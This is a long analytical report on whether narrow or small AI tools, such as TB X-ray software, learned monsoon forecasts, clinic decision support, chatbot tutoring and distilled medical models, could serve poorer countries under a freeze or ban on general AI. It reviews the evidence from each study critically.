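Since 2021, WHO has said that software may replace human readers when programmes screen people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the evidence for it as low-certainty. WHO (2025) kept the recommendation in a newer guideline. In June 2025, WHO approved six products, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025).

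The case for letting software replace radiologists in tuberculosis screening is fairly strong. Copelyn describes a 2021 comparison of five products in which qXR caught 90 percent of cases and cleared 74 percent of people without the disease, compared with 89 and 63 percent for the radiologists. Many poorer countries now screen with such software, and Michigan Public's *AI steps in to detect the world's deadliest infectious disease* (2025) describes a screening session at a community health centre in Mali.

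Better software may not overcome the limits of X-rays. *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa* found that an average of 83 percent of confirmed cases across 17 surveys had an abnormal X-ray. A programme that tests only people with visibly abnormal lungs will miss most of the other 17 percent, whether a person or software reads the X-rays.

### The model that flagged a quarter of abnormal X-rays

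Mousa argues that AI often fails outside the places it was trained on. Her first example is a tuberculosis model that flagged only about 25 percent of the abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study. The figure seems to come from *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (Fehr, Konigorski and colleagues, 2021), which used version 5 of CAD4TB in rural KwaZulu-Natal.

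The team began with a pilot of 1,090 people and set the software's cut-off at 60, because earlier studies had found that this level caught more than 80 percent of tuberculosis cases. A radiologist later judged 198 of the X-rays abnormal, of which the software had flagged 54, or 27.3 percent. The team then had to visit people at home to collect the sputum samples it should have taken at the screening camp, and could not reach 22 of those people.

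This was a failure, but the original cut-off of 60 would have missed about a third of the 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis, not three-quarters. In the full survey of 9,914 people, the radiologist called 2,002 X-rays abnormal, and only 80 of those people had confirmed tuberculosis. An abnormal X-ray can also show an old scar or another disease, and the radiologist had instructions to call anything doubtful abnormal.

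The cut-off came from clinics, where patients arrive because they feel ill. The survey team sought people out at home, and 79 of the 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis reported no symptoms. Their lungs often showed only slight damage, so they got lower scores. Emily Wong, one of the researchers, told Copelyn that the software learns from X-rays of very sick patients and so associates tuberculosis with severe cases. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the company has not published details of its training data.

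Fehr and colleagues lowered the cut-off to 25. In the pilot data, this caught 84.8 percent of the abnormal X-rays. In the main survey, it sent most participants for a sputum test, and the laboratory ran about 50 tests for each case it confirmed. The extra testing also found 19 people with tuberculosis whose X-rays had looked normal to the radiologist.

A new cut-off doesn't make the software better at telling sick people from healthy ones. Given a random person with confirmed tuberculosis and a random person without it, version 5 scores the sick person higher about 78 percent of the time. The figure is 96 percent for people whose X-rays looked like tuberculosis to the radiologist. Subtle disease is hard for everyone to detect, though. Version 6 later matched the radiologist at a cut-off of 47, catching about as many cases with a similar number of sputum tests.

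Cut-offs also don't carry over from one product to another. Qin and colleagues found that at a cut-off of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1, one product caught 89 percent of cases while two others caught fewer than half. Version 7 of CAD4TB had caught 90 percent of cases at a cut-off of 50 in an earlier study, but it caught only 64 percent in Qin and colleagues' South African sample. A health ministry therefore needs a local pilot before it starts screening, and probably another after each major update. Fehr and colleagues recommend testing everyone's sputum in the pilot, because otherwise nobody knows which cases the software missed.

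Mousa also cites a skin-disease app whose developers reported about 70 percent accuracy on mostly light-skinned patients. In Uganda, the right diagnosis was among the app's top five suggestions only 17 percent of the time, and it never recognised fungal infections, the most common condition in the sample. Lowering a cut-off would not fix this, because the app chooses between diseases. It would need new training images from patients like those in Uganda.

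### From the scan to the cure

A high score helps a patient only if a sputum test and treatment follow. Software reads the X-rays, but a screening programme still needs an X-ray machine, people to run it, and someone to persuade residents to come. The technology is at least easy to move. Fehr and colleagues' X-ray truck ran on solar panels, and the software scored each image within a minute without an internet connection.

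The sputum test is a bigger obstacle. In their survey, 1,112 of the 6,142 people who needed one couldn't produce a sample at the camp. WHO has identified this as a barrier, along with the cost of equipment and the lack of laboratory tests where patients seek care (Clinical Lab Products, 2026). In March 2026, WHO recommended tests that can be done close to the patient, and tongue swabs, which don't require coughing up mucus (WHO, 2026). These could improve screening as much as better software could.

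Scott and colleagues estimated the effects of using software to screen people first, so that fewer take a sputum test. Testing everyone would cost $4,698 for each person found and started on treatment. Testing only those the software flagged would cost $2,207 to $3,745, depending on the cut-off, but would find only 40 to 59 percent of people with tuberculosis, compared with 65 percent if everyone took the test.

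With a budget of $1 million, that is about 213 people treated without the software and between 267 and 453 with it. This holds only if the team can find enough extra people to screen at the same cost. The software is therefore most useful to a programme that has more people to screen than tests to give them. A programme that could afford to test everyone would find more cases without it. The cost estimates are preliminary, but the reasoning seems sound.

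After diagnosis, a tuberculosis patient needs months of medicine and a clinic to supply it. Mousa points out that spotting a tumour with AI does little for a patient who can't get chemotherapy. This objection is weaker for tuberculosis because most patients get treatment. Clinical Services Journal's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges* reports that 8.3 million people were diagnosed and got access to treatment in 2024, about 78 percent of those who fell ill. Coverage of rapid diagnostic tests was only 54 percent.

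These figures suggest that finding and confirming cases limits the number of lives saved more than medicines do. Once a programme has an X-ray machine and software, the sputum test is probably the step that limits it most. This is an inference from coverage, not a measurement of deaths, and the limiting step will vary by country. Some of the missing 2.4 million people may also have received unreported treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a research review, also lists confirmatory testing capacity among the factors that determine the software's value.

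Money could become a tighter limit than any of these. In 2024, foreign donors paid for most of South Africa's screening software. The Global Fund bought 38 copies and the American aid agency USAID bought 8. WHO warned in 2025 that funding problems threatened countries' progress against tuberculosis.

Reading X-rays was the main bottleneck in compensating miners for silicosis, a lung disease they get from breathing in silica dust. No laboratory test confirms the disease, so a panel of doctors decides from the X-ray whether a miner gets compensation. About a decade ago, South Africa had a backlog of more than 100,000 claims. A 2022 study found that software classified gold miners' X-rays much as doctors did, and the government plans to use the software. A quicker reading could lead directly to a payment, though it can't cure the disease.

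### Forecasting weather without simulating it

A conventional weather forecast is a physics simulation that requires a supercomputer. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into millions of boxes and give each one a temperature, pressure, wind and humidity based on current observations. The computer then uses the equations of physics to work out what happens in every box over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of the forecast. Forecasters run the simulation many times with slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain the result is.

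A learned model replaces the equations with patterns from past weather. Its developers train it on decades of records to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. It then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. A simulation that advances ten minutes at a time needs 1,440 steps for a ten-day forecast, while a learned model that advances six hours at a time needs 40. AI chips can also do the arithmetic in each of those 40 steps quickly. Training takes a lot of computing, but afterwards a single chip can produce a forecast in minutes.

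A poorer country's weather office can therefore use a good global model without owning a supercomputer, but someone else still needs one. The training records come from weather centres that combine observations with physics simulations, and most learned models need a similar estimate of current weather to start from. Satellites and weather stations are also still essential. Africa's first mobile phones depended on the old network in a similar way, since most of their calls went to landlines.

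Some models combine physics-based forecasting with machine learning. AlphaGalileo's *India's AI monsoon predictions 'inspire investment'* describes Google's NeuralGCM as one of these hybrids. NeuralGCM became the basis for India's forecasts for farmers.

### India's monsoon forecasts

More than 100 million Indian farmers wait for the monsoon rain before planting. If they sow after an early shower and a dry spell follows, the seedlings can die and they have to buy seed again. If they wait too long, they lose part of the growing season. Farmers have usually relied on experience and word of mouth to decide when to plant (University of Chicago, 2025).

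In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI forecasts by text message to 38 million farmers, up to four weeks before the rains. The programme covered 13 states, according to *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers* (2025), by the non-profit Precision Development. University of Chicago researchers had tested several models and got the best results by blending NeuralGCM with historical data and a learned model from the European weather centre. Precision Development designed the messages and tested them with farmers, because forecasts expressed in probabilities are easy to misread.

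The University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* reports that the forecasts correctly predicted the start of the rainy season. The team says they also predicted an unusual dry spell while the monsoon was advancing, which would have been very useful to know before sowing. But this is the organisers' own account of one season, and one correctly predicted dry spell is little evidence of how often the forecasts are right. A better test would compare the forecasts' error in predicting the start of the rains in each district with the error of a guess based on the average date in past years.

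India's weather office has since launched a forecast of its own. Outlook Business reports that the forecast combines conventional models with AI and predicts when the monsoon will reach each block, an administrative area smaller than a district. The office issues it every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead, and the minister for earth sciences said its error was around four days. Such a forecast could be very useful in blocks where the monsoon's arrival date varies by weeks, but it adds little where the rains usually arrive within a few days of the same date.

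The new forecast turns a special project into a permanent public service, which matters more for development than one good season. The 2026 monsoon was an early chance to check the four-day figure against actual rainfall. A fair check would count false starts as well as dates, because a farmer who sows before a dry spell may lose more than one who waits a few days too long.

### What farmers do with a forecast

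Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (2025) lists decisions that farmers could change in response to a forecast, such as when to plant, whether to buy more seed and whether to switch crops. A farmer who receives the forecast by phone still has to trust it and be able to afford a different plan.

A forecast can leave a farmer better off even if he harvests less that year. If he expects the rains to come late, he might plant less land and waste less on crops that would have failed.

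Mousa cites a review of randomised studies of other kinds of farming advice, which found that the advice often increased farmers' knowledge and sometimes changed their methods, but had inconsistent effects on yields and profits. Many farmers lacked credit to buy what the advice called for, or a market for a larger crop. A monsoon forecast may do better than most advice because waiting a week to sow costs little, though switching to another crop is harder for a farmer who has already bought seed.

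Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) states that text-message weather services raised yields by up to 66 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, citing the group's own earlier research. The report doesn't specify the crop or country, or how the farmers compared with others who got no messages. Because the figure is given as "up to" 66 percent, it describes the best result rather than a typical one.

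A farmer who avoids losing a whole sowing could easily harvest 66 percent more than a neighbour who doesn't. But an average gain of that size would be very surprising, because a text message adds no water or fertiliser. If the figure comes from comparing subscribers with other farmers, the subscribers may have had better land or more money. Until someone traces the figure to a study with a fair comparison, it shouldn't be used to estimate the value of AI forecasts.

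### Scoring both tools on Thurber's tests

For the tests that Thurber proposed, the alternative to the X-ray software is a radiologist who reads screening X-rays, and the alternative to the learned forecast is a physics simulation that a country would have to run itself.

| Narrow tool | What it would replace | Proven in richer countries | Avoids costly infrastructure | Works as well for the user |
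|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis X-ray software | Radiologists who read screening X-rays | Partly | Partly | Yes, with a local cut-off |
| Learned weather forecasts | A national physics simulation | Partly | Yes | Probably |

The X-ray software only partly passes the first test because much of the evidence comes from poorer countries, where tuberculosis is common. This is hardly a weakness, since a Dutch hospital trial would be less informative for a South African clinic than Fehr and colleagues' survey was. On infrastructure, a programme using the software doesn't have to find a scarce specialist, but it still needs all the same X-ray machines and laboratories.

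A European weather centre backs machine-learned forecasts, but predicting the monsoon's arrival for individual farmers is largely India's own experiment. Machine-learned forecasts avoid a major expense, as long as richer countries keep sharing observations and starting conditions. The score for users is only "probably" because it is based mainly on the organisers' report of a single season.

Both tools would score lower if compared with a general system, because each does only the task it was built for. The forecast texted to the farmer doesn't identify what is eating his crop. A nurse who rules out tuberculosis still has to find the cause of the patient's cough, and clinics have begun to try assistants built on language models for that.

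## AI tools that rest on general-purpose models

Clinics, schools and small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria have tried AI tools that each do one job, such as checking a clinician's notes or tutoring pupils in English. Each tool runs on one of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, with added instructions for the job, though it looks as specialised as the tuberculosis software. People could keep using these tools under a freeze, but not under a return to narrow AI. Small models might replace some of them, but developers usually make small language models with the help of large ones.

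### A second opinion in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, handle more than 1,000 visits a day. In 2019 and 2020 Penda added decision trees to its electronic records to remind staff what to do for some common conditions. The decision trees and other efforts to improve care raised adherence to national guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year. But the reminders helped little with the wide variety of other cases.

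Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, covers every visit. When a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o along with a summary of local guidelines and some example responses. The model returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red warning before they continue, but they can ignore its advice. Penda didn't train its own medical model, so it can easily switch to another general-purpose one.

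*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Most of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, so a more independent test was important.

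Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. But the two groups of clinicians were unevenly spread across the clinics. After allowing for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The tool may therefore have prevented a few failures, at most about 13 per 1,000 patients, or none.

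The tool did improve the clinicians' documented work. Experts judged their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often, and their notes more complete. Of 1,000 red warnings, the experts considered 92 percent wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 20 percent in full and ignored 23 percent. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, less than the roughly 15 cents that clinics saved on antibiotics, but the 4 cents excludes the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

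If Penda had to give up GPT-4o, it could go back to its decision trees and keep much of what they achieved. Its clinicians would probably make more mistakes in cases the rules don't cover. The trial gives no clear evidence that patients would be sicker two weeks later, but Penda already had regular audits and good digital records, and a clinic with lower standards might lose more.

### After-school English in Benin City

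In the World Bank study *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested a six-week tutoring programme in nine Nigerian state schools. Over twelve 90-minute sessions, pupils aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4 at the time. Teachers gave the pupils a first prompt, written to make the chatbot act as a tutor instead of handing over answers, and then kept them on task.

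The researchers drew lots among 1,328 pupil volunteers to decide who would be offered the programme. Those offered it scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than the others, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. They also did better in the school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's material. Pupils who were already doing well gained most, as did those from better-off families. For some of the poorer pupils, this was one of their first times using a computer.

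The control group got no extra lessons, so the gain reflects both the chatbot and up to 18 hours of supervised English practice. A teacher with a textbook might have produced some of the gain in the same time. Only 64 percent of the pupils offered tutoring and 50 percent of the others took the final test. De Simone and colleagues adjusted for the missing pupils in two ways and still found a gain. San Martin and Sajid (2025), who checked *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank, reproduced all its tables and figures, so the calculations are sound.

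The researchers equate the gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. That comparison depends as much on how little pupils usually learn in a year as on the chatbot's effect. They also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full school year, which assumes that the thirtieth week would help as much as the sixth. Adak, Hazra and colleagues reviewed the wider research in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) and concluded that tutors built on language models can improve learning, but the benefit depends on how lessons are structured and how researchers measure it. There is much less evidence on whether pupils remember what they learned.

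Narrow software can teach too. De Simone and colleagues cite an Indian after-school programme in which software chose exercises to suit each pupil. Over four and a half months, the programme raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi. The Hindi gain is about the same as the Nigerian gain in English, though it took longer. But such software needs a bank of thousands of questions and often a paid licence, while the Nigerian schools used a free chatbot that could make up exercises as needed.

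### Business advice that helped some and hurt others

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 Kenyan business owners to receive either an AI adviser they could message on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The adviser was GPT-4 with instructions to offer three to five practical suggestions suited to small Kenyan firms, such as raising money from family and friends instead of venture capitalists. The owners ran poultry farms, fast-food stalls and other small businesses, and half were 26 or younger.

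On average, the adviser made no clear difference to revenue or profit. But firms that had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with it, while firms that had been doing well did about 15 percent better. The gain could more easily be due to chance than the loss.

The researchers first thought that struggling owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The final version of the paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, drops this explanation. Struggling and stronger owners had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they carried out different suggestions. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026) argues that struggling owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgment to reject it.

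A general adviser therefore depends on its user's judgment, much as X-ray software depends on a sputum test. The trial didn't test a narrower tool, such as one that only kept accounts and warned when stock was low. Such a tool would require less judgment and might have spared the weaker owners their losses, but it couldn't have helped the stronger ones decide whether to change a menu.

### Why people want smaller models

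All three tools need an internet connection and a foreign company willing to keep providing the service. Power cuts and network failures were common during the Benin City programme, though pupils could still use the chatbot in most sessions. The World Bank, whose researchers ran that trial, also promotes "small AI", its term for affordable tools that meet a local need and can run on ordinary devices such as phones.

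Kapur (2025), in *AGI vs. AAI*, makes a similar case for "applied AI". He would judge a tool by whether it fixes a real problem and works on a patchy mobile connection or a refurbished phone. One of his examples, PlantVillage Nuru, is a narrow tool that helps Kenyan farmers identify crop diseases offline. But he notes that many developers in poorer countries adapt open general-purpose models, such as Meta's LLaMA, to Kiswahili or Hindi. These models aren't narrow, though they are smaller and cheaper than the best ones.

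*A Frugal AI Framework for India*, a white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), proposes a procedure for choosing a model. A public agency would first define exactly what users need, then ask whether it needs AI at all, and only then pick the smallest model that does the job with a tested safety margin. If a ministry only wants to sort farmers' messages by crop, a simple classifier may be enough. The framework would also cap total resource use, because cheaper AI could lead people to use more of it, as happened with cars and refrigerators.

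Using the smallest model that can do a job is sensible advice for a country with little computing power, and it would save money with or without a ban. But that model may still be a general-purpose one. In *How can AI accelerate the green transition?*, Sainte-Marie, Simmet and Terrier (2026) add that specialised models are easier to build, so more firms can make them. They describe specialisation as a later stage, after developers have built systems meant to do a bit of everything.

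### Small and specialised models against general ones

The most encouraging result for small models comes from Kenya. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses. Four were general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3. The fifth was MedGemma, a small medical model from Google that a clinic could run on modest hardware. Six family doctors scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

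MedGemma did about as well as the other models. The five models scored between 4.25 and 4.72 on agreement with medical guidelines, compared with 2.86 for a group of mostly junior Kenyan doctors. o3 usually came first, but the margins of error overlapped. The comparison with the doctors may overstate the models' advantage, because the doctors wrote by hand in a workshop and lost marks for omissions.

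The models' answers date from July and August 2025, and general-purpose models have improved a great deal since. No published study seems to have compared a tuned small model with the best models of late 2026 on cases like these. The result may still hold on this test, since a score of 4.7 out of 5 leaves little room for a better model to score higher, though harder cases might show a gap. Even if a stronger model exists, a clinic mainly needs to know whether the small one is good enough for its patients.

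In Rwanda, a specialised medical model did worse than general-purpose ones. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from community health workers and had experts score the answers to about 500 of them. In English, the general-purpose models Gemini-2 and GPT-4o averaged 4.56 and 4.53 out of 5, while the medical model, Meditron-70B, scored lowest of the five models tested, at 3.99. In Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, Meditron's answers were unusable. The other four models lost only 0.15 points on average and still scored higher than the local doctors and nurses.

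A general-purpose model also replaced a narrow local tool for part of the translation. The team had translated 2,784 questions with a tool built by Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan company, before deciding that GPT-4o, a model built mainly for English speakers, could do the rest. They kept using the company's speech recognition software to turn the health workers' recordings into text.

A specialised model can fall behind because the general-purpose model it was built on is old, and the usual remedy is to start again from a newer one. Meditron is a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra medical training, and it came out about a year before the Gemini model that beat it. MedGemma was built on a newer general-purpose model, Google's Gemma, and did much better, so Meditron's failure doesn't prove that specialisation is a mistake.

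### How distillation works

In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. A health ministry could use this method to build a model that answers health workers' questions on a phone without an internet connection.

1. The ministry collects 100,000 questions like the ones its health workers ask.
2. A large model answers them.
3. Doctors, or another model, throw out the bad answers.
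4. The small model reads each question and tries to predict the large model's answer, one word or part of a word at a time. The training program then adjusts the small model's parameters to make the large model's wording more likely.
5. The ministry tests the small model on questions it held back from training.

At the Rwandan study's prices, 100,000 answers in English would cost about $350 from a large model and $543,000 from local general practitioners. The practitioners' fees were probably higher than usual, but the difference would still be huge at normal rates.

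A small model can learn more if it also sees how likely the large model thought each possible answer was. Training then tries to reduce this penalty:

- penalty = −(sum, over possible answers, of the large model's probability × ln(small model's probability))

In an invented example, a child has a fever and is breathing fast, and the models must name the likeliest cause.

| Model | Pneumonia | Malaria | Something else | Penalty |
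|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 70% | 25% | 5% | – |
| Small model, overconfident | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.40 |
| Small model, more cautious | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.77 |

A small model that matches the large one exactly gets the lowest possible penalty, 0.75. If training used only the answer "pneumonia", the overconfident model would get the better score. With the full probabilities, the small model also learns that malaria is a serious possibility. Developers can get these probabilities from their own models or from open ones, but usually not in full from a model that a company offers only as a paid service.

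A distilled model keeps only part of the large model's ability, mostly on questions like those in its training, and it copies any mistakes that nobody removed. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) describes distillation into small, specialised models as one of two main paths for language models. The other is to keep making them larger, which also produces better models to distil from.

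### Other help from large models

Developers often save most of the work by starting from the weights (trained parameters) of an open general-purpose model, which already encode grammar and common facts. They then adjust these weights through further training on, for example, medical notes or Kiswahili text. Spelda and Stritecky (2025) point out in *Security practices in AI development* that people can do this further training cheaply on high-end consumer computers.

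Large models also write training material, such as exercises, dialogues and invented patient cases. The tutors in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which teach ten African languages to English-speaking beginners, were trained on data that several large models generated. Generating material this way is especially tempting for languages with few textbooks online, but a model that is weak in a language will also write poor exercises in it.

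A third use is grading answers. To train a chatbot, developers traditionally ask people to rank alternative answers, then train a second model to predict those rankings and reward the chatbot accordingly. Spelda and Stritecky explain that developers often save money by having an existing model rank the answers instead.

Graders are also useful after a tool is launched. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each of Rwanda's 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, having experts check the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid. Model grading is cheaper but can give a different result. In Penda's first study, clinicians with the tool made 13 percent fewer treatment errors according to doctors' ratings, and 22 percent fewer according to GPT-4.1's.

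### Could small models do without large ones?

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train small models without relying on a large model for training data. They would start with a knowledge graph, a map of facts and the links between them. A medical graph might record that the kidneys clear a certain drug from the body and that a certain disease damages the kidneys. A program can follow these two links to write a question about whether a patient with the disease can safely take the drug. The answer comes from the graph, so people can check it. Thousands of such questions would teach a small model to combine facts in its field.

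One model could then split up each request and pass the parts to the right specialist models. Belova and colleagues argue that this would use far less energy than one giant model, and that many of the specialist models could run on phones. They also think large models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, which already have strict rules. The Kenyan and Rwandan results suggest that large models are more useful outside those fields than this view implies, though answering a health worker's question may not take very deep reasoning.

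Even this plan needs some general AI. A small general-purpose model receives requests and passes them on, and the specialists must learn ordinary language before they can learn from the graph. Belova and colleagues expect the whole set of models to approach the breadth of general AI as it grows, so regulators might not treat it as narrow.

People could also write the training data. At the Rwandan study's prices, 100,000 answers would cost $543,000, which is a lot for a small company but affordable for a health ministry with a donor. The answers might be worse, since experts rated the models' answers above those of local clinicians, but more experienced doctors could check them. Replacing the starting weights would be much harder. A model needs an enormous amount of text to learn a language from scratch, and the result would probably be another general-purpose model.

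### What would continue under a ban

A freeze would allow most of this to go on, while a return to narrow AI would stop most of it.

| How a tool uses a general-purpose model | Under a freeze | Under a return to narrow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it every request, as the Kenyan and Nigerian tools do | Yes, with existing models | No |
| Starts from its weights | Yes, within limits on retraining | Probably not, if the tool can still do many other tasks |
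| Learns from its answers by distillation | Yes, from existing models | Only finished tools that are narrow enough |
| Trains on material it wrote | Yes | Only with material that already exists |
| Has it grade answers | Yes | No |

Under a freeze, small models could keep improving for some years as developers got better at distilling the existing large ones. Progress would then probably slow, because there would be no better large models to distill. The draft treaty's ban on research into cheaper training could also cover research into better ways to distill general-purpose models.

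Under a return to narrow AI, regulators would have to decide whether MedGemma counts as narrow, since it specialises in medicine but began as a general-purpose model. A classifier that only labels patients' messages as urgent or not urgent would be easier to defend as narrow, even if it learned from labels supplied by GPT-4o. A health ministry could keep using the classifier, but to update it, the ministry would have to pay people to label new messages instead of using GPT-4o.

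Tools that have to interpret and write ordinary language, including most AI tutors and advisers, depend most on general-purpose models. A return to narrow AI would affect the tuberculosis software and the weather models much less, because they were trained on X-rays and weather records and don't rely on a language model.

These narrow AI tools may depend on the technology they are meant to replace, much as cheap solar panels came from Chinese factories that expanded using coal power. So the longer developers keep improving general-purpose models before a ban, the better the small models that poorer countries could have when it starts. But waiting would also prolong the danger that the ban is meant to prevent.

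## What the cases share and where they differ

In each case so far, people used a substitute for something older, larger or more general. The table compares these substitutes. The X-ray software replaces a radiologist and the weather forecasts replace a physics simulation, so only the last row compares smaller AI with larger AI.

| Substitute | Does it do the same job? | Is it cheaper? | What must already be in place? | Who makes it? | Did anyone ban the older technology? |
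|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones for landlines, Africa | Yes, and people can carry them | Yes | Masts, electricity | Foreign manufacturers, local operators | No |
| Mobile money for cash couriers and banks, Kenya | Yes for payments, partly for saving and credit | Yes, for small transfers | Phones, agents, cash, banks | Vodafone and Safaricom | No |
| Small solar systems for the grid, Bihar | No, mostly lights and phone charging | No, because of grid subsidies | Very little | Private suppliers such as Husk | No |
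| Rooftop solar for the grid, Pakistan | By day | Yes, for those who can pay upfront | Savings, and the grid or batteries at night | Mostly Chinese factories | No |
| Electric cars for petrol cars, Ethiopia | Mostly in the capital | Often | Chargers, steady electricity, mechanics | Mostly Chinese factories | Yes, new imports |
| X-ray software for radiologists | Yes, for tuberculosis screening | Probably, where radiologists are scarce | X-ray machines, sputum tests, medicines | Specialist companies | No |
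| Learned forecasts for physics simulations, India | Probably | Yes, to run | Observations, past records, phones | Google, the European weather centre, Indian agencies | No |
| Small language models for large ones, Kenya and Rwanda | Sometimes | Yes | Usually a large model to learn from | Mostly American companies | No |

Only Ethiopia's government banned the older technology. Elsewhere people could still use it, and many did when the substitute met only some of their needs. Villagers in Bihar moved to the grid, and Pakistanis with solar panels use the grid after dark. A country that returned to narrow AI alone would lose this fallback, so it would be more like a driver in Bahir Dar, Ethiopia, than a Pakistani family with solar panels.

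The substitutes that spread widely without a ban were cheaper for the people who bought them. Each removed one expensive requirement but left others. Phones still needed masts, and X-ray software still needed sputum tests.

Many of the substitutes also came from makers that had not skipped the older stage, such as China's solar factories. Ethiopia's ban didn't restrict the Chinese factories that supply its cars, but a worldwide ban on general AI would restrict the makers of small models as well as the users.

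### Doubts about an AI leap

*World Bank Chief 'Not Certain' Developing Nations Can Leapfrog With AI* (Harris, 2025) reports that Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, said in October 2025 that he wasn't sure developing countries could leapfrog into AI as Africa had into mobile money. He explained why at a conference in Singapore the following May, in the World Bank's *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*. Large language models need a lot of computing power, electricity, data and people who know how to use them, and he thinks very few poorer countries have all four. He would rather promote small AI, such as an app that lets a farmer photograph a diseased leaf and find out which pesticide to use. Banga still described the most advanced models as beyond many countries' "immediate reach" in *Remarks by World Bank Group President Ajay Banga* (2026).

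This argument applies better to building large models than to using them. Penda's clinicians in Nairobi, for example, use GPT-4o cheaply over the internet, and someone else supplies the computing power.

Deena Mousa doubts that poor countries will gain much even as users. An entry-level internet device costs the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa about 99 percent of a month's income. AI helps office workers most, but about 57 percent of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture, compared with 3 percent in high-income ones. AI will therefore displace fewer workers in low-income countries, but it will also make fewer of them more productive. She also doubts that a technology will attract the inputs it lacks just because it is useful. Electricity has been useful for 140 years, but about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa still don't have it.

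Rethink Priorities approaches the question through three views of why countries stay poor.

- **Geography.** Tropical countries suffer from disease, heat and poor soils. AI looks most promising here, because it can help with diagnosis, crop breeding and forecasts.
- **Institutions.** Growth depends on laws and officials that protect people from those in power. AI could help an honest tax office, but it also makes surveillance cheaper for a government that wants to stay in power without delivering much.
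- **Trade.** Countries have usually grown rich by moving workers from farms into factories that export. If robots make factory work cheap in rich countries, low wages lose their appeal, and AI also threatens the call centres that some economists saw as another way up.

Rethink Priorities concludes that AI may ease problems that are not the main ones holding countries back. Its analysis doesn't cover a ban, but most of the gains Rethink Priorities expects from geography could come from narrow tools, which a ban would allow. A return to narrow AI would also protect some call-centre jobs, though it wouldn't stop facial recognition, which is narrow too.

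### Those who expect a leap

Banga's own institution, the World Bank, is more hopeful than he is. Its *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) announced a report in which the bank argues that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided that governments quickly improve power, connectivity, skills and institutions. The bank estimates that AI could make 16.2 percent of jobs in these countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7 percent in rich countries. This average includes middle-income countries such as India, while Mousa's figures on farming describe the poorest ones, which would explain why the two seem to contradict each other.

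The condition about power and skills is hard to meet. Fewer than half the people in low-income countries have electricity and only about a quarter have internet access, according to the full report, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The report says countries can leapfrog a special-purpose technology, as they did with landlines, but can hardly leapfrog a general-purpose one, such as electricity, because later technologies build on it.

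The report classes AI as a general-purpose technology, and it counts X-ray software and weather models as part of that technology along with chatbots. The rule that poorer countries can't skip a general-purpose technology therefore doesn't settle whether they need general AI or whether narrow AI would be enough.

Siddiqi argues in *Africa's Ambitious Machines* that narrow tools already do a lot in Africa, and that people overlook them because "AI" has come to mean the latest language model. Apollo Agriculture's software uses satellite images, phone data and repayment records to score farmers for credit, and reaches more than 350,000 of them in Kenya and Zambia. Other systems can warn of food shortages in the Horn of Africa up to three months ahead. These figures show that the tools are in use, but they don't measure whether borrowers became richer or aid arrived in time.

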